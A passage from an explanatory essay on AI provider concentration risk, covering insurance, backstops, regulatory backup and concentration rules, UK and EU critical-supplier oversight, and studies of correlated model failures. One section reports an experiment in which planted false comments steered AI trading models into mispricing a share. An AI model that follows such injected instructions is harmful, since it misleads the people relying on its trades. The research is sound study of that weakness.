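A discount encourages real precautions only if the insurer can tell them from cheap imitations. Suppose a hospital could sign up with a second provider for $10,000 a year without testing whether staff could switch. An insurer that can't distinguish this from the $150,000 backup must give both the same discount, and hospitals will choose the cheaper one. The insurer would then hold too little money to pay claims in the week when the untested backups fail.

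Cyber insurance is a cautionary example. Allen summarises a 2025 study in which the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the policy scholar Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. The insurers set shallow security requirements and may have helped finance criminals by paying clients' ransoms. Trout and colleagues describe the same competitive pressure and want reinsurers to insist on minimum standards, so that strict insurers don't lose clients to lax ones.

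Allen proposes licensing independent verification organisations to check AI systems against measurable standards. Connecticut has passed a law allowing up to five of them in a pilot from July 2027, and firms that pass a check could use the result as evidence in court. Fathom, the nonprofit that devised this approach, paid for Allen's research. Weil objects that AI developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis.

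Allen replies that the checkers would need a public licence and that their staff could not own shares in the firms they check. Those rules would remove some conflicts of interest, but a checker could still win business by being lenient. An insurer that has kept enough of the risk itself has better reason to be strict, because it pays if a backup fails.

### A mutual, catastrophe bonds and a backstop

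Even with good data and careful checking, someone still has to pay for the $1 billion week. Trout and colleagues suggest several sources of money beyond ordinary insurance. One is a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, for the companies that develop the most advanced models. It would be a pool whose members agree to share one another's large losses.

Suppose five providers each supply 100 hospitals, and each model has an independent 1% chance of failing for a week. As with the five unrelated disasters, a single $1 billion reserve would be enough, and cover would cost about $252,000 per hospital. Members of a mutual would also have a reason to inspect one another, as American nuclear operators do. But like Friedman's plan, a mutual would fail if one attack stopped all five models, because it would owe $5 billion and hold only $1 billion.

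Catastrophe bonds would bring in investors from outside the industry. They put up money in advance and earn high interest, but lose the money if a defined disaster occurs. A bond needs a trigger that everyone can observe. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* suggests an outage, a withdrawn model or a set total of claims, but says the market has not agreed on any of them. A bond that paid out after 24 hours offline would cover the hospitals' lost week, but would pay nothing if the model stayed online for a week and left drug allergies out of patients' records.

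The last resort is a backstop, a government promise to pay losses above a set amount. Governments adopted such schemes for nuclear accidents and terrorism after private insurers refused or withdrew cover. Allen proposes one for AI as a third measure, citing figures from the blueprint by Trout and colleagues. Private insurers would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry-funded pool would pay the next tens of billions, and the government would pay losses above that. Allen would wait for incident data before setting the amounts, and would have the law define in advance which AI failures qualify.

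*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* predicts that firms will first add second suppliers, insurers will cap or exclude losses from providers' failures, and some industries will set up mutuals. Bonds and government schemes would come last, because no AI failure has yet been costly enough to force them. China has moved sooner on government support, with four agencies calling in March 2026 for a national reserve to back insurance for AI and other favoured technologies. The country's largest property insurer already sells AI policies, but they cover matters such as copyright, not outages.

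Allen argues that if the optimists are right and private cover grows, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. In the hospital example, though, it would lower premiums from the first day. Suppose the government pays everything above the first $1.5 million of each hospital's claim, free of charge. The insurer now needs $150 million instead of $1 billion, and the premium falls from $892,000 to about $134,000. A backup still costs $150,000, which is more than the premium it would save, so no hospital buys one, and all 100 are insured without being better prepared.

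Charging for the backstop would change this. The government expects to pay $8.5 million a year on average, or $85,000 per hospital. If it charged each hospital without a backup $85,000 a year, going without one would cost about $219,000 a year and hospitals would buy the backup again. Trout and colleagues are wary of American terrorism insurance for a related reason. In practice it works as a subsidy, and there is evidence that it has encouraged moral hazard. Allen prefers the nuclear scheme, which resembles Friedman's plan and would share its weakness if careful providers paid as much as careless ones.

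## The view that regulators should require buffers and backups

A government can charge hospitals for going without a backup even if it doesn't insure them. It can also require them to hold reserves, buy backups or divide their business among several providers. Supporters of such rules often cite banking, where regulators raised minimum reserves sharply after the 2008 crisis because banks had kept too little. They disagree about whether AI rules should require financial reserves or a working substitute.

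### What each tool does to a hospital's choice

The simplest tool is to charge each hospital without a backup for the loss to others that it can expect to cause. In the hospital example, the charge is 1% of $20 million, or $200,000 a year. With the hospital's own expected loss of $100,000, going without a backup then costs $300,000 a year, so the hospital buys one for $150,000. If all 100 hospitals do so, the government collects no money from the charge.

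The regulator can get the figure somewhat wrong because any charge above $50,000 has the same effect. A regulator who thought failures were a third as likely as they are would still set a high enough charge. A charge also allows exceptions. A remote hospital whose backup would cost $400,000 a year would pay the charge instead, which is the right result because the backup would prevent only $300,000 of expected losses.

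A capital requirement makes a firm hold a minimum amount of its owners' money to absorb losses. Suppose that money costs a hospital 8% a year and that the regulator waives the requirement for hospitals with a backup. A requirement of $625,000 then costs $50,000 a year, which is just enough to make the hospital indifferent between holding the money and buying the backup. A larger requirement makes the backup cheaper. But a buffer of $625,000 would cover only a sixteenth of the hospital's own loss in a bad week, and hospitals that buy the backup don't hold even that. The requirement therefore acts as a charge for not having a backup, and it leaves no buffer at the hospitals that buy one.

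A regulator that requires backups doesn't have to predict how hospitals respond to prices, but it does have to check that the backups work. The remote hospital must also spend its $400,000 unless the regulator grants an exemption.

Concentration limits cap dependence on one supplier. Suppose each provider may serve at most 20 of the 100 hospitals, so five providers share them. Each hospital still has a 1% chance a year of losing its model, and it still won't pay for a backup. At least one provider now fails in about 5% of years instead of 1%, but each failure stops only 20 hospitals, and the other 80 can take many of their patients. If this cut the outside loss from $20 million to $5 million per hospital, a backup would prevent $150,000 of expected losses a year, which equals its price. The hospitals would no longer be underinvesting, although each would still face the same risk of losing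 its model.

| Rule | Yearly cost to a hospital of having no backup | Does it buy one? | Hospitals stopped by one provider's failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | No | 100 |
| Charge of $200,000 | $300,000 | Yes | 0 |
| Capital requirement of $1 million, waived with a backup | $180,000 | Yes | 0 |
| Required backup | $100,000 plus any penalty | Yes, if the penalty is large enough | 0 |
| At most 20 hospitals per provider | $100,000 | No | 20 |

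A regulator could instead apply the limit inside each firm, for example by forbidding a hospital to run more than half its work on one model. The hospital would lose half its work twice as often, so its average loss would be about the same, but its staff would know both models. If all the hospitals chose the same two providers, however, a failure at either one would still affect all 100.

### Money that absorbs a loss and equipment that prevents one

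A financial buffer big enough to cover a hospital's own $10 million loss would cost $800,000 a year, more than five times the price of a backup, and it would not treat any patients. Money is the right protection when the loss is financial. If a bank's AI approves bad loans for a year, a second system can't recover the money, but capital keeps the bank solvent. Money also helps after a silent fault, when a hospital has to pay staff to recheck thousands of summaries, and after failures that nobody foresaw. Equipment and trained staff are better when services that people need immediately, such as emergency care or payments, suddenly stop.

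*Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement* (2026) applies this distinction to AI providers. After 2008, regulators identified the banks whose failure would be catastrophic and made them hold enough equity and long-term debt to absorb their own losses. Mendonca and Baily would have regulators identify, in the same way, the AI providers, cloud platforms and chip makers on which the financial system depends. Instead of holding more equity and debt, important AI providers would have to show that they have spare systems, that they can switch to them, and that their customers could replace them in practice. Financial firms that use a single provider would face concentration limits, like the rules that stop a bank lending too much to one borrower.

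Requiring redundancy suits outages, because a provider with ample capital can still go offline. But a second data centre helps only if it doesn't share the first one's fault, so it doesn't protect against a bad update sent to both. A provider also can't prove on its own that customers could replace it, since that depends on its rivals' spare capacity and on whether the customers have tried a rival's model. Mendonca and Baily's short opinion piece doesn't say how much redundancy would be enough. They consider the financial risk manageable and worry more about jobs.

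### Matching rules to market failures

The European Systemic Risk Board is the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, December 2025), a report for the board's scientific committee, lists three kinds of market failure that AI can create or worsen and matches policies to them.

| Market failure | How AI contributes | Matching policy |
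|---|---|---|
| Imperfect competition | Very high start-up costs keep new providers out, so users may have no alternative | Competition policy and consumer protection |
| Unequal information | Providers know far more than users, who often cannot check what a model tells them | Transparency, including labels that state when and how a financial product uses AI |
| Bounded rationality (people's limited time, knowledge and attention) | Users trust plausible answers too readily and neglect events missing from past data | The same labels, plus a requirement that firms using AI understand its risks |

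Changes to financial regulation would supplement these policies. Banks might need to hold more capital against operational failures, including AI-assisted cyberattacks, and supervisors could require extra capital from a bank that uses AI carelessly. Regulators might also revise the limits on large exposures and expand the use of circuit breakers in financial markets.

Even with many competing providers, full information and perfect judgement, a hospital would ignore the two-thirds of the loss that falls on other people, so none of the three failures quite describes the hospitals' problem. Cecchetti and colleagues come closest to addressing it when they suggest "skin-in-the-game" requirements, which would give AI providers a stake in the outcome. They compare these to the collateral that a mortgage borrower must put up, and add that the requirements would work only if the law made clear who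 is responsible when AI does harm.

A capital requirement could be expensive, as the hospital example shows. The provider with $1 billion rejects $20 million of testing because it could lose only $1 billion of the $3 billion it would owe. If a regulator made it hold $3 billion, it would do the testing, but at 8% the extra $2 billion would cost $160 million a year. Ordering the tests would cost $20 million. A capital requirement is therefore worth considering mainly when the regulator doesn't know which precautions work, or when the provider already has the money.

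Cecchetti and colleagues conclude that existing tools, with some adjustment, are probably enough to keep the financial system resilient. But they write that concentration among AI providers and the similarity of their models, which are the main sources of correlated failure, may call for changes beyond the present framework. EU financial authorities cannot regulate the providers, because the providers are not financial institutions and most are based outside the EU. The report's classification is careful, but it relies on judgement to link features of AI to market failures and does not estimate the size of those links.

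### Crises that outrun the authorities

Buffers also matter when AI systems all work as intended but react in the same way. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) models investors who must decide during a shock whether to stay or pull out their money. Staying costs c and pays b if no crisis follows. Pulling out has a payoff of zero. A crisis happens if the share of investors who pull out exceeds θ, the share that the system can survive losing. A buffer, such as banks' cash reserves, raises θ.

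AI changes the outcome in three ways:

- **Better information.** Investors who read the system's condition more accurately make fewer needless withdrawals when it is sound. When it is weak, nearly all of them leave at once.
- **Shared information.** If AI systems learn from the same public data, each can guess what the others will do. More than one outcome then becomes possible, and a run can start simply because everyone expects one.
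- **Speed.** AI investors always get out in time, while human investors succeed only with probability p. If a fraction μ of the investors are AI, a crisis happens whenever θ is below (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

Suppose c/b is 0.4 and human investors who try to leave succeed half the time. If no investors use AI, a crisis happens when the system can't survive losing 20% of them. The figure rises to 30% if half the investors use AI and 40% if all do. With AI, more of those who try to leave succeed, so the system needs a bigger buffer to survive the same scare. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to make ordinary days calmer, and crises harder to see coming, faster and more severe.

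A similar run could happen outside finance. If the AI purchasing agents at 100 hospitals all ordered extra antibiotics at the first report of a shortage, their orders would cause the shortage they were meant to guard against. The buffer here would be a stockpile.

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that how likely a crisis is depends on how well the authorities prepare. They want central banks to build their own AI systems, connect them directly to those of private firms, and keep a register of the AI that firms use for critical work. They also propose emergency lending that starts automatically. If it is known that a central bank will intervene once prices fall by a certain amount, AI investors have no reason to adopt strategies that pay off only after a bigger fall.

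The formal model contains no central bank, so these proposals are reasoned extensions of it. A drawback of the automatic lending is that every firm can predict it, and Farhi and Tirole showed that predictable rescues encourage banks to take the same risks together. Cecchetti and colleagues would use circuit breakers more widely, while Danielsson and Uthemann fear that advanced AI would anticipate the halts and trade around them.

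In November 2026, the Bank of England warned that AI agents responding to similar information could amplify market swings and shortages of cash, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

### Which rules reach AI providers

British banks and insurers already face something close to a required backup. They must identify their most important services, set the longest tolerable disruption to each, and show that they could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible emergency. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to manage technology risks, test their systems, report incidents and monitor their suppliers. *The AI Resilience Gap* concludes that both regimes cover any AI that such a service depends on, so a bank can't wait for special AI rules before planning for the loss of its model.

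However, limits on time offline do not cover silent faults, so *The AI Resilience Gap* proposes that firms also decide in advance how inaccurate a model may become before they treat it as having failed.

These duties fall on the firms that use AI. Separate rules cover their suppliers, but so far they apply mostly to cloud and data companies. In November 2025 the EU named 19 technology firms as critical to finance, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and IBM, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was on the list. Cecchetti and colleagues read DORA as covering critical suppliers only for their cloud computing. On their reading, it aims to keep those suppliers running but doesn't address the wider risks they create.

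The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten financial stability. It designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle in July 2026. BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 followed on November 17, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. The Bank of England and two other financial regulators can demand information from designated suppliers, assess their resilience and enforce rules written for them, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The suppliers must manage risks to their critical services and update regulators and customers during major incidents.

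Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is among the nine designated firms. Google and Microsoft are, but oversight covers only certain services they sell to British financial firms. That may or may not include the AI models that banks rent through those companies' clouds. The government expects the number of designated firms to stay small, although the law sets no maximum.

British financial firms already depend heavily on outside AI, which is present in 53% of their high-materiality AI systems (those that matter most to the firm), according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). The trade body UK Finance notes that the Bank of England's policy committee has pointed to frontier AI providers as companies whose trouble could disrupt many firms at once, and that the Bank expects resilience from important technology suppliers whether or not the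 Treasury has designated them. That expectation has less force than a rule a regulator can enforce against the supplier.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that AI developers should share responsibility with the banks that use their models. A developer knows some of the weaknesses that are hidden from the bank, but not how the bank uses the model. A rule that made the bank solely responsible would therefore require it to control weaknesses it can't see. Under the paper's proposal, the bank would keep the main responsibility, and developers would share it according to what they know and can control.

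### What came of the call for AI stress tests

A stress test makes firms work out what a defined disaster would do to them. Mendonca and Baily suggest testing for three AI disasters: the failure of a major cloud provider, a regulator's action against a dominant model, and a political crisis that interrupts the supply of chips. Firms that use AI in critical work would have to show they could absorb the shock.

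For the hospitals, the most useful result might be a list of their backup providers. A hospital can test its own backup, but only someone who sees all 100 plans would notice that they rely on the same second provider, which has room for only 20 of them.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British financial authorities for waiting to see how AI developed. It recommended AI-specific stress tests, as 林 (2026) reports in *英國金融監管機構籲擴權 應對金融服務AI風險*. The committee also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

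By early December the Treasury had designated large cloud companies but no specialist AI developer. In October the Bank of England was still considering a test, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank confirmed in late November that its 2027 operational resilience test would include a frontier AI scenario. The committee will therefore get a test in 2027 rather than 2026.

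The test will mainly examine cyberattacks that advanced AI makes easier, and the disruption they cause, so it may reveal little about a week in which a provider's model stops or gives wrong answers without an attack. Two smaller exercises come closer to that scenario. In October an industry group rehearsed the disruption of a global cloud provider, and the authorities planned a December exercise on how they would coordinate during several simultaneous frontier AI incidents.

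### Hospitals, power and transport

Outside finance, governments have long required organisations to prepare for failures, but few of the rules concern AI suppliers. Rules that predate general-purpose AI require American hospitals to have emergency power and a contingency plan for losing electronic patient records. The EU's NIS2 directive requires large energy, transport and health organisations to plan for continuity, including backups, and to manage the security of their suppliers. Grid operators also keep generating capacity in reserve in case a power station fails.

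The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties to high-risk systems, which include AI that helps run electricity supply or road traffic safely. These systems must be robust, and the act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. But a political agreement in May 2026 postponed most of these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to *The AI Resilience Gap*. A tool that drafts discharge letters may not count as high-risk, even if its failure would stop work at 100 hospitals.

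Britain regulates self-driving vehicles mainly before they reach the road. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* explains that the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for certification and what amounts to a driving test. One such test can find a fault shared by every vehicle that runs the same software, but it can't protect against later outages of the provider's servers or faults introduced by new updates.

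Hospitals can also fall into a gap between the rules for different industries. British financial regulators may inspect Microsoft's cloud services because banks rely on them, but they can't inspect the services Microsoft sells to hospitals. Hospitals benefit if Microsoft fixes a weakness that affects both them and banks, but financial regulators have no reason to look for one that affects only hospitals.

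### What the rules might cost

The obvious objection to requiring backups is that both the backups and the supervision cost money. British regulators are consulting until January 19, 2027, on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical third parties, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). If suppliers pay, their customers may face higher prices.

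Requiring backups wastes $3 million a year if the chance of failure is 0.4%, but not requiring them loses $15 million a year if the chance is 1%. A regulator unsure which figure is right should require backups if it thinks the probability that the 1% figure is right is above one in six. This result depends on the $20 million outside loss, which would be much harder to establish for travel agencies than for hospitals. A regulator could also save money by requiring backups at only the 60 hospitals where they would do the most good.

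Rules can also protect large companies from smaller rivals. Suppose compliance costs every provider $5 million a year, whatever its size. A provider with 1,000 customers can recover that by charging each of them $5,000, while one with 20 customers must charge each $250,000. Capital requirements are even harder on a young company that can't raise money cheaply. The British approach limits this problem by designating only a few large suppliers.

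Some rules help smaller companies compete. If 100 hospitals must each hire a second provider, smaller companies gain 100 possible customers. A concentration limit makes the largest provider give up business. The objection that regulation entrenches large companies is therefore much stronger against capital requirements and detailed compliance duties than against backup requirements. Even backup requirements could favour the largest companies if a regulator accepted only a few well-known providers.

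### Backups on paper and fallbacks in common

*The AI Resilience Gap* warns about fallbacks that exist only in documents. A bank may install an AI assistant and keep its call centre as the backup. Because the call centre is often quiet, managers have a reason to cut its staff each year until it can no longer handle the calls, even though the written plan stays the same. The remedy is to run the service without AI from time to time and see whether staff can cope.

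Penalties can make compliance worthwhile. In the previous section's example, an untested second subscription costs a hospital $10,000 a year, which is $140,000 less than a working backup. But the working backup also saves the hospital an average of $100,000 a year, so the hospital gains only $40,000 a year by cheating. If inspectors test one hospital in ten each year, a fine above $400,000 outweighs that gain on average. The tests also need to be realistic, because a drill that everyone expects on a quiet Sunday shows little about whether the backup would work on a busy Monday morning in winter.

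Rules can also make firms more alike. Danielsson and Uthemann observe that financial regulations give banks common data requirements, which leads their AI systems to interpret the market similarly. An approved list of backup models could likewise make hospitals more alike, since they might all pick the best-known one.

A regulator can reduce this risk by requiring a result instead of a product. For example, it could make each hospital show that it can treat patients safely for a week without its main model, whether through another provider, a model on its own computers or staff working by hand. It could also apply the concentration limit to the backups. If each backup provider can take on 20 hospitals in an emergency, the regulator would accept no more than 20 plans that name it, and the hundred hospitals would need at least five different fallbacks.

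## Do AI systems from different providers fail independently?

A backup from a second provider is useful only if it keeps working when the first provider's model fails. So far the hospital example has assumed that it always does. Let s be the share of the main model's failures that also hit the backup. The backup then prevents only the rest of the losses, so its value to society falls from $300,000 a year to

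(1 − s) × $300,000.

If a backup costs $150,000, it is worth its price to society only when s is at most one half. A hospital that counts only its own losses stops buying at a lower value of s. If backups cost $75,000, hospitals buy them on their own only when s is below one quarter.

An insurer has a similar threshold, since it must hold a full reserve unless the hospitals lose both systems less than once in 200 years. If all the hospitals have the same backup and s is 0.6, the backup cuts each hospital's premium by only about $37,000 a year.

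If the two models failed independently, s would be well under one in a thousand, because each model's failure weeks are rare and would seldom coincide. Most research has tested whether AI systems fail together more often than chance would predict, and it usually finds that they do. A backup can still be worth buying in that case. An s of 20% would be about 500 times the chance level, but the backup would still be worth $240,000 a year.

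### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers faced this question long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs every version and takes the majority answer. If the teams make unrelated mistakes, the majority is almost never wrong.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile, and they ran the programs on a million random test cases. The programmers had worked without contact, yet their programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if the failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of error, mainly in the geometry.

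*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Five agent tools and 23 models generated 69 programs, of which 48 passed the original screening test. In the million test cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected by chance. Many programs made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs from different tools, and of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

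Majority voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three failed 131 times. One very bad program accounts for over half of the 387-failure average, and the other two members of a group can outvote it. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the group makes, and the groups that failed at all averaged about 416 failures each.

A hospital's backup takes over instead of voting, so a different calculation from the same data is more useful here. If one of the 21 faulty programs is replaced by a program picked at random from the other 47, there is a 57% chance that the substitute has no failures and about a 25% chance that it fails on exactly the same inputs. Counting every program equally, s is between 25% and 43%, which is low enough to justify a backup at $150,000. The data cover only one small program with an unusually precise specification, so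 the range is weak evidence about patient records.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of that improvement. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, so asking one model the same question in two ways is a poor substitute for asking two models. The programs' failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows. This matters because a hospital would most want its backup to behave differently in unusual conditions.

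### Whether better models fail more alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of 14,042 questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On a second set with more answer choices, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed only two to seven percentage points more often. Accurate models agreed more than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

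Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a similarity score for pairs of models that corrects for their accuracy. They found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so the models' errors probably don't explain the whole gap.

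In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (September 2026), researchers at MIT and Harvard asked seven models to trade a share in 64 scenarios that varied the gap between its price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. They ran each scenario five times per model and averaged the trades. Because buying an underpriced share is simply correct, they removed the part of each trade that the gap explained and compared the rest across all 21 pairs of models. Pairs of more capable models were more alike in this remaining behaviour. Sharing a provider had no significant effect on similarity.

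Such a correlation limits what a firm can gain by adding models. Suppose N models each have leftover behaviour with variance σ², a measure of how widely it scatters, and the average correlation between them is ρ. The variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows. The second doesn't depend on N, so it sets a floor. The researchers estimated σ² at 0.021 and the floor at 0.010. The variance would fall to about 0.016 with two models and about 0.011 with eight. If the eight models were independent, it would fall to 0.003. Diversification therefore removes about half of the variance, and most of the benefit comes from the first few models.

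The paper supports this floor better than it supports the claim that buying from more providers leaves the main cause of the similarity in place. It lists eight models, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and any seven of them include only three pairs that share a provider, too few to show much about the effect of sharing one. All 21 pairs also reuse the same seven models, so they provide less information than 21 independent observations would. The list runs from a very small Llama model to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the weakest models' answers may have been close to noise, which would not correlate with other models' answers. It is unclear whether the pattern would hold among the strong models that businesses choose between today.

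Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code. In their tests, stronger models' failures resembled those of other companies' models less than weaker models' failures did. They suggest that strong models avoid the simple errors that weak models share, so the failures that remain are more specific to each model.

The results may be compatible, because the researchers measured different things. Nogueira and colleagues recorded whether two programs failed the same test, while Kim and colleagues recorded whether two models that were already wrong gave the same wrong answer. Better models could fail together less often but give the same wrong answer more often when they do. Nogueira and colleagues' measure is much closer to s.

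### Hard cases

Two models can also fail together because a question is hard, even if they have nothing else in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their measure ignores this. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which shares an author with the earlier work, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards. In the new analysis, a model's chance of answering correctly depends on its ability and the question's difficulty. Most of the unexplained agreement shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative.

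In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, a small independent study from August, Zinner (2026) found a similar result with 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median was 0.498 on Goel and colleagues' score, where zero means no more agreement than chance. After adjustment for difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018. When Zinner gave ten models 1,500 new questions, a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained after the adjustment. The groups of models that tended to fail together hardly matched the companies that made them.

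Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models in the study had answered enough of the same questions to compare, and the whole analysis can't be rerun from the published files.

Even if difficulty explains all of the agreement, the losses still coincide. Suppose one patient record in ten is hard, perhaps because the allergy appears only in a handwritten note. Each model gets every easy record right and 60% of the hard ones wrong, and their errors on hard records are independent. Each model is then wrong on 6% of records. But the main model fails only on hard records, so when it fails, the backup also fails 60% of the time. Adjusting for difficulty reduces the correlation to zero, yet s is 0.6 and the backup isn't worth $150,000.

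Hard records usually reach different hospitals on different days, so most of this harm is spread over time. Failures become correlated when the same difficulty reaches every hospital at once, such as a new drug whose name resembles an older one or a change in the layout of a national laboratory's reports. All 100 hospitals could then make the same kind of mistake in the same week, whichever providers they use.

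A second model can still help by checking the first. A hospital could run both and have a nurse review every record on which they differ. In the example, the backup is also wrong on 60% of the main model's errors. If the two models give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, as on Kim and colleagues' first set of questions, the comparison misses 36% of the main model's errors and catches 64%. The backup alone would be right on only 40% of them. A free-text summary can go wrong in more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so comparing summaries might catch more errors, but it would also raise more false alarms.

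Jo and colleagues point out that adjusting for difficulty may hide real similarity, because analysts estimate a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If every model has the same blind spot, the method records a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, those models no longer seemed alike, but the resemblance reappeared as they added models from other companies. They can't tell whether the commercial models in their data agree because the questions are hard or because the models share blind spots. They also prove that a flexible enough definition of independence can explain away any pattern of agreement.

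A hospital checking whether its backup will work can largely ignore this dispute, because s is the same under either explanation. The explanation matters when the hospital chooses a remedy. If the records themselves are hard, it needs better records or more staff. If the models share a blind spot from their training, a model trained on different data might not have it.

### The same wrong information

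Models can also fail together because they receive the same bad information. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* studied this by simulating a market in a single share for 100 rounds. The share's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds, and fell to 90 after another third. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were AI models that saw an estimate of the true value.

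At first, while the AI traders' information was accurate, their similar behaviour was useful. The more of them there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value, because they bought when the share was cheap and sold when it was expensive.

The researchers then gave every AI trader eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and telling it to use a lower figure. This time, the price moved further from the true value as the AI traders' share of the market grew. When every trader was an AI, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The share of the models' trades that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with harmless comments to between 42% and 68% with the false ones, depending on the model.

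The experiment used a stylised market with one asset, and the researchers ran each condition with false comments only three times. The comments also told the models what to do, so the experiment partly measures how readily models follow instructions. Each simulated market contained only one model, either Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet or a version of Gemini, so the results don't show how a mixture of providers would behave. But the comments misled all three models, which suggests that mixing them would not have helped much.

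The same paper gives a reason to expect this. It divides a model's leftover behaviour into a part shared with models of the same family, a part shared by all models in the same environment, and a part unique to that model. Using models from different families reduces the correlation in the first part but not in the second. For example, if a drug database lists a dose ten times too high, a hospital's main model and its backup will both read the wrong number.

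Zinner found that how large this effect is depends heavily on what the models share. Severely contradictory instructions made joint failures 4.3 times as common. When Zinner gave six recent models the same wrong evidence, the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Zinner had predicted that varying the sources of evidence would do more to keep models from failing together than replacing one model service with another. Two tests suggested the opposite, which is mildly encouraging for hospitals that pay for a second provider.

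### Shared parts behind separate products

A hospital may buy products from two software companies without realising that both send their questions to the same underlying model, or to two models in the same data centre. For an outage of that model or data centre, s is 100%, even though the hospital buys from two companies.

*Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes a report of November 23, 2026, in which Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen distinguish concentration from correlation. Concentration is reliance on the same providers, models or infrastructure, while correlation is similar mistakes by separate systems. Concentration is easier to see, since a hospital can ask each supplier which model and cloud it uses. Correlation may be noticed only later, when complaints or lawsuits at unrelated organisations start to look alike.

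The report rests on 50 interviews between July and September, 36 with Zurich's own executives and 14 with outside specialists. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the report does not measure how often shared failures happen or what they cost. Zurich sells insurance, so it has a commercial interest in how clients see these risks. Still, the report sensibly advises organisations to trace their dependence on AI beyond their direct suppliers and test whether they can switch to an alternative.

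### Which failures a second provider covers

| Failure | Does a second provider help? |
|---|---|
| One provider's servers go down | Yes, if the second runs elsewhere and has room for the extra work |
| A provider or government withdraws one model | Yes, unless the second model is withdrawn too |
| A bad update to one model | Yes, once somebody notices the fault |
| A cloud region used by both providers fails | No |
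| Records that are hard for every model | Partly, and more as a check than as a replacement |
| Wrong information that both models read | Very little |
| An attack that works on many models | Very little |

The first three rows cover the failures that have made the news so far, including the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026. Each starts inside one company or with an order aimed at it, so there is little reason to expect a rival's model to fail in the same hour. However, none of the experiments above studied outages, so the first two rows are based on reasoning about causes rather than measured overlap.

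The value of a backup therefore depends on which failures do the most harm. Suppose s is 5% for outages and withdrawals and 70% for shared mistakes. If outages and withdrawals cause 80% of the harm, s is 18% overall and the backup is worth $246,000 a year to society. If shared mistakes cause 80% of the harm, s is 57% and the backup is worth $129,000 a year, less than it costs. Researchers who disagree about the value of a second provider may be thinking of different failures.

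Measuring s on the work that deployers actually do, weighted by harm, would settle this point. This is fairly easy for outages, because anyone can compare two providers' public incident reports and count the hours in which both were down.

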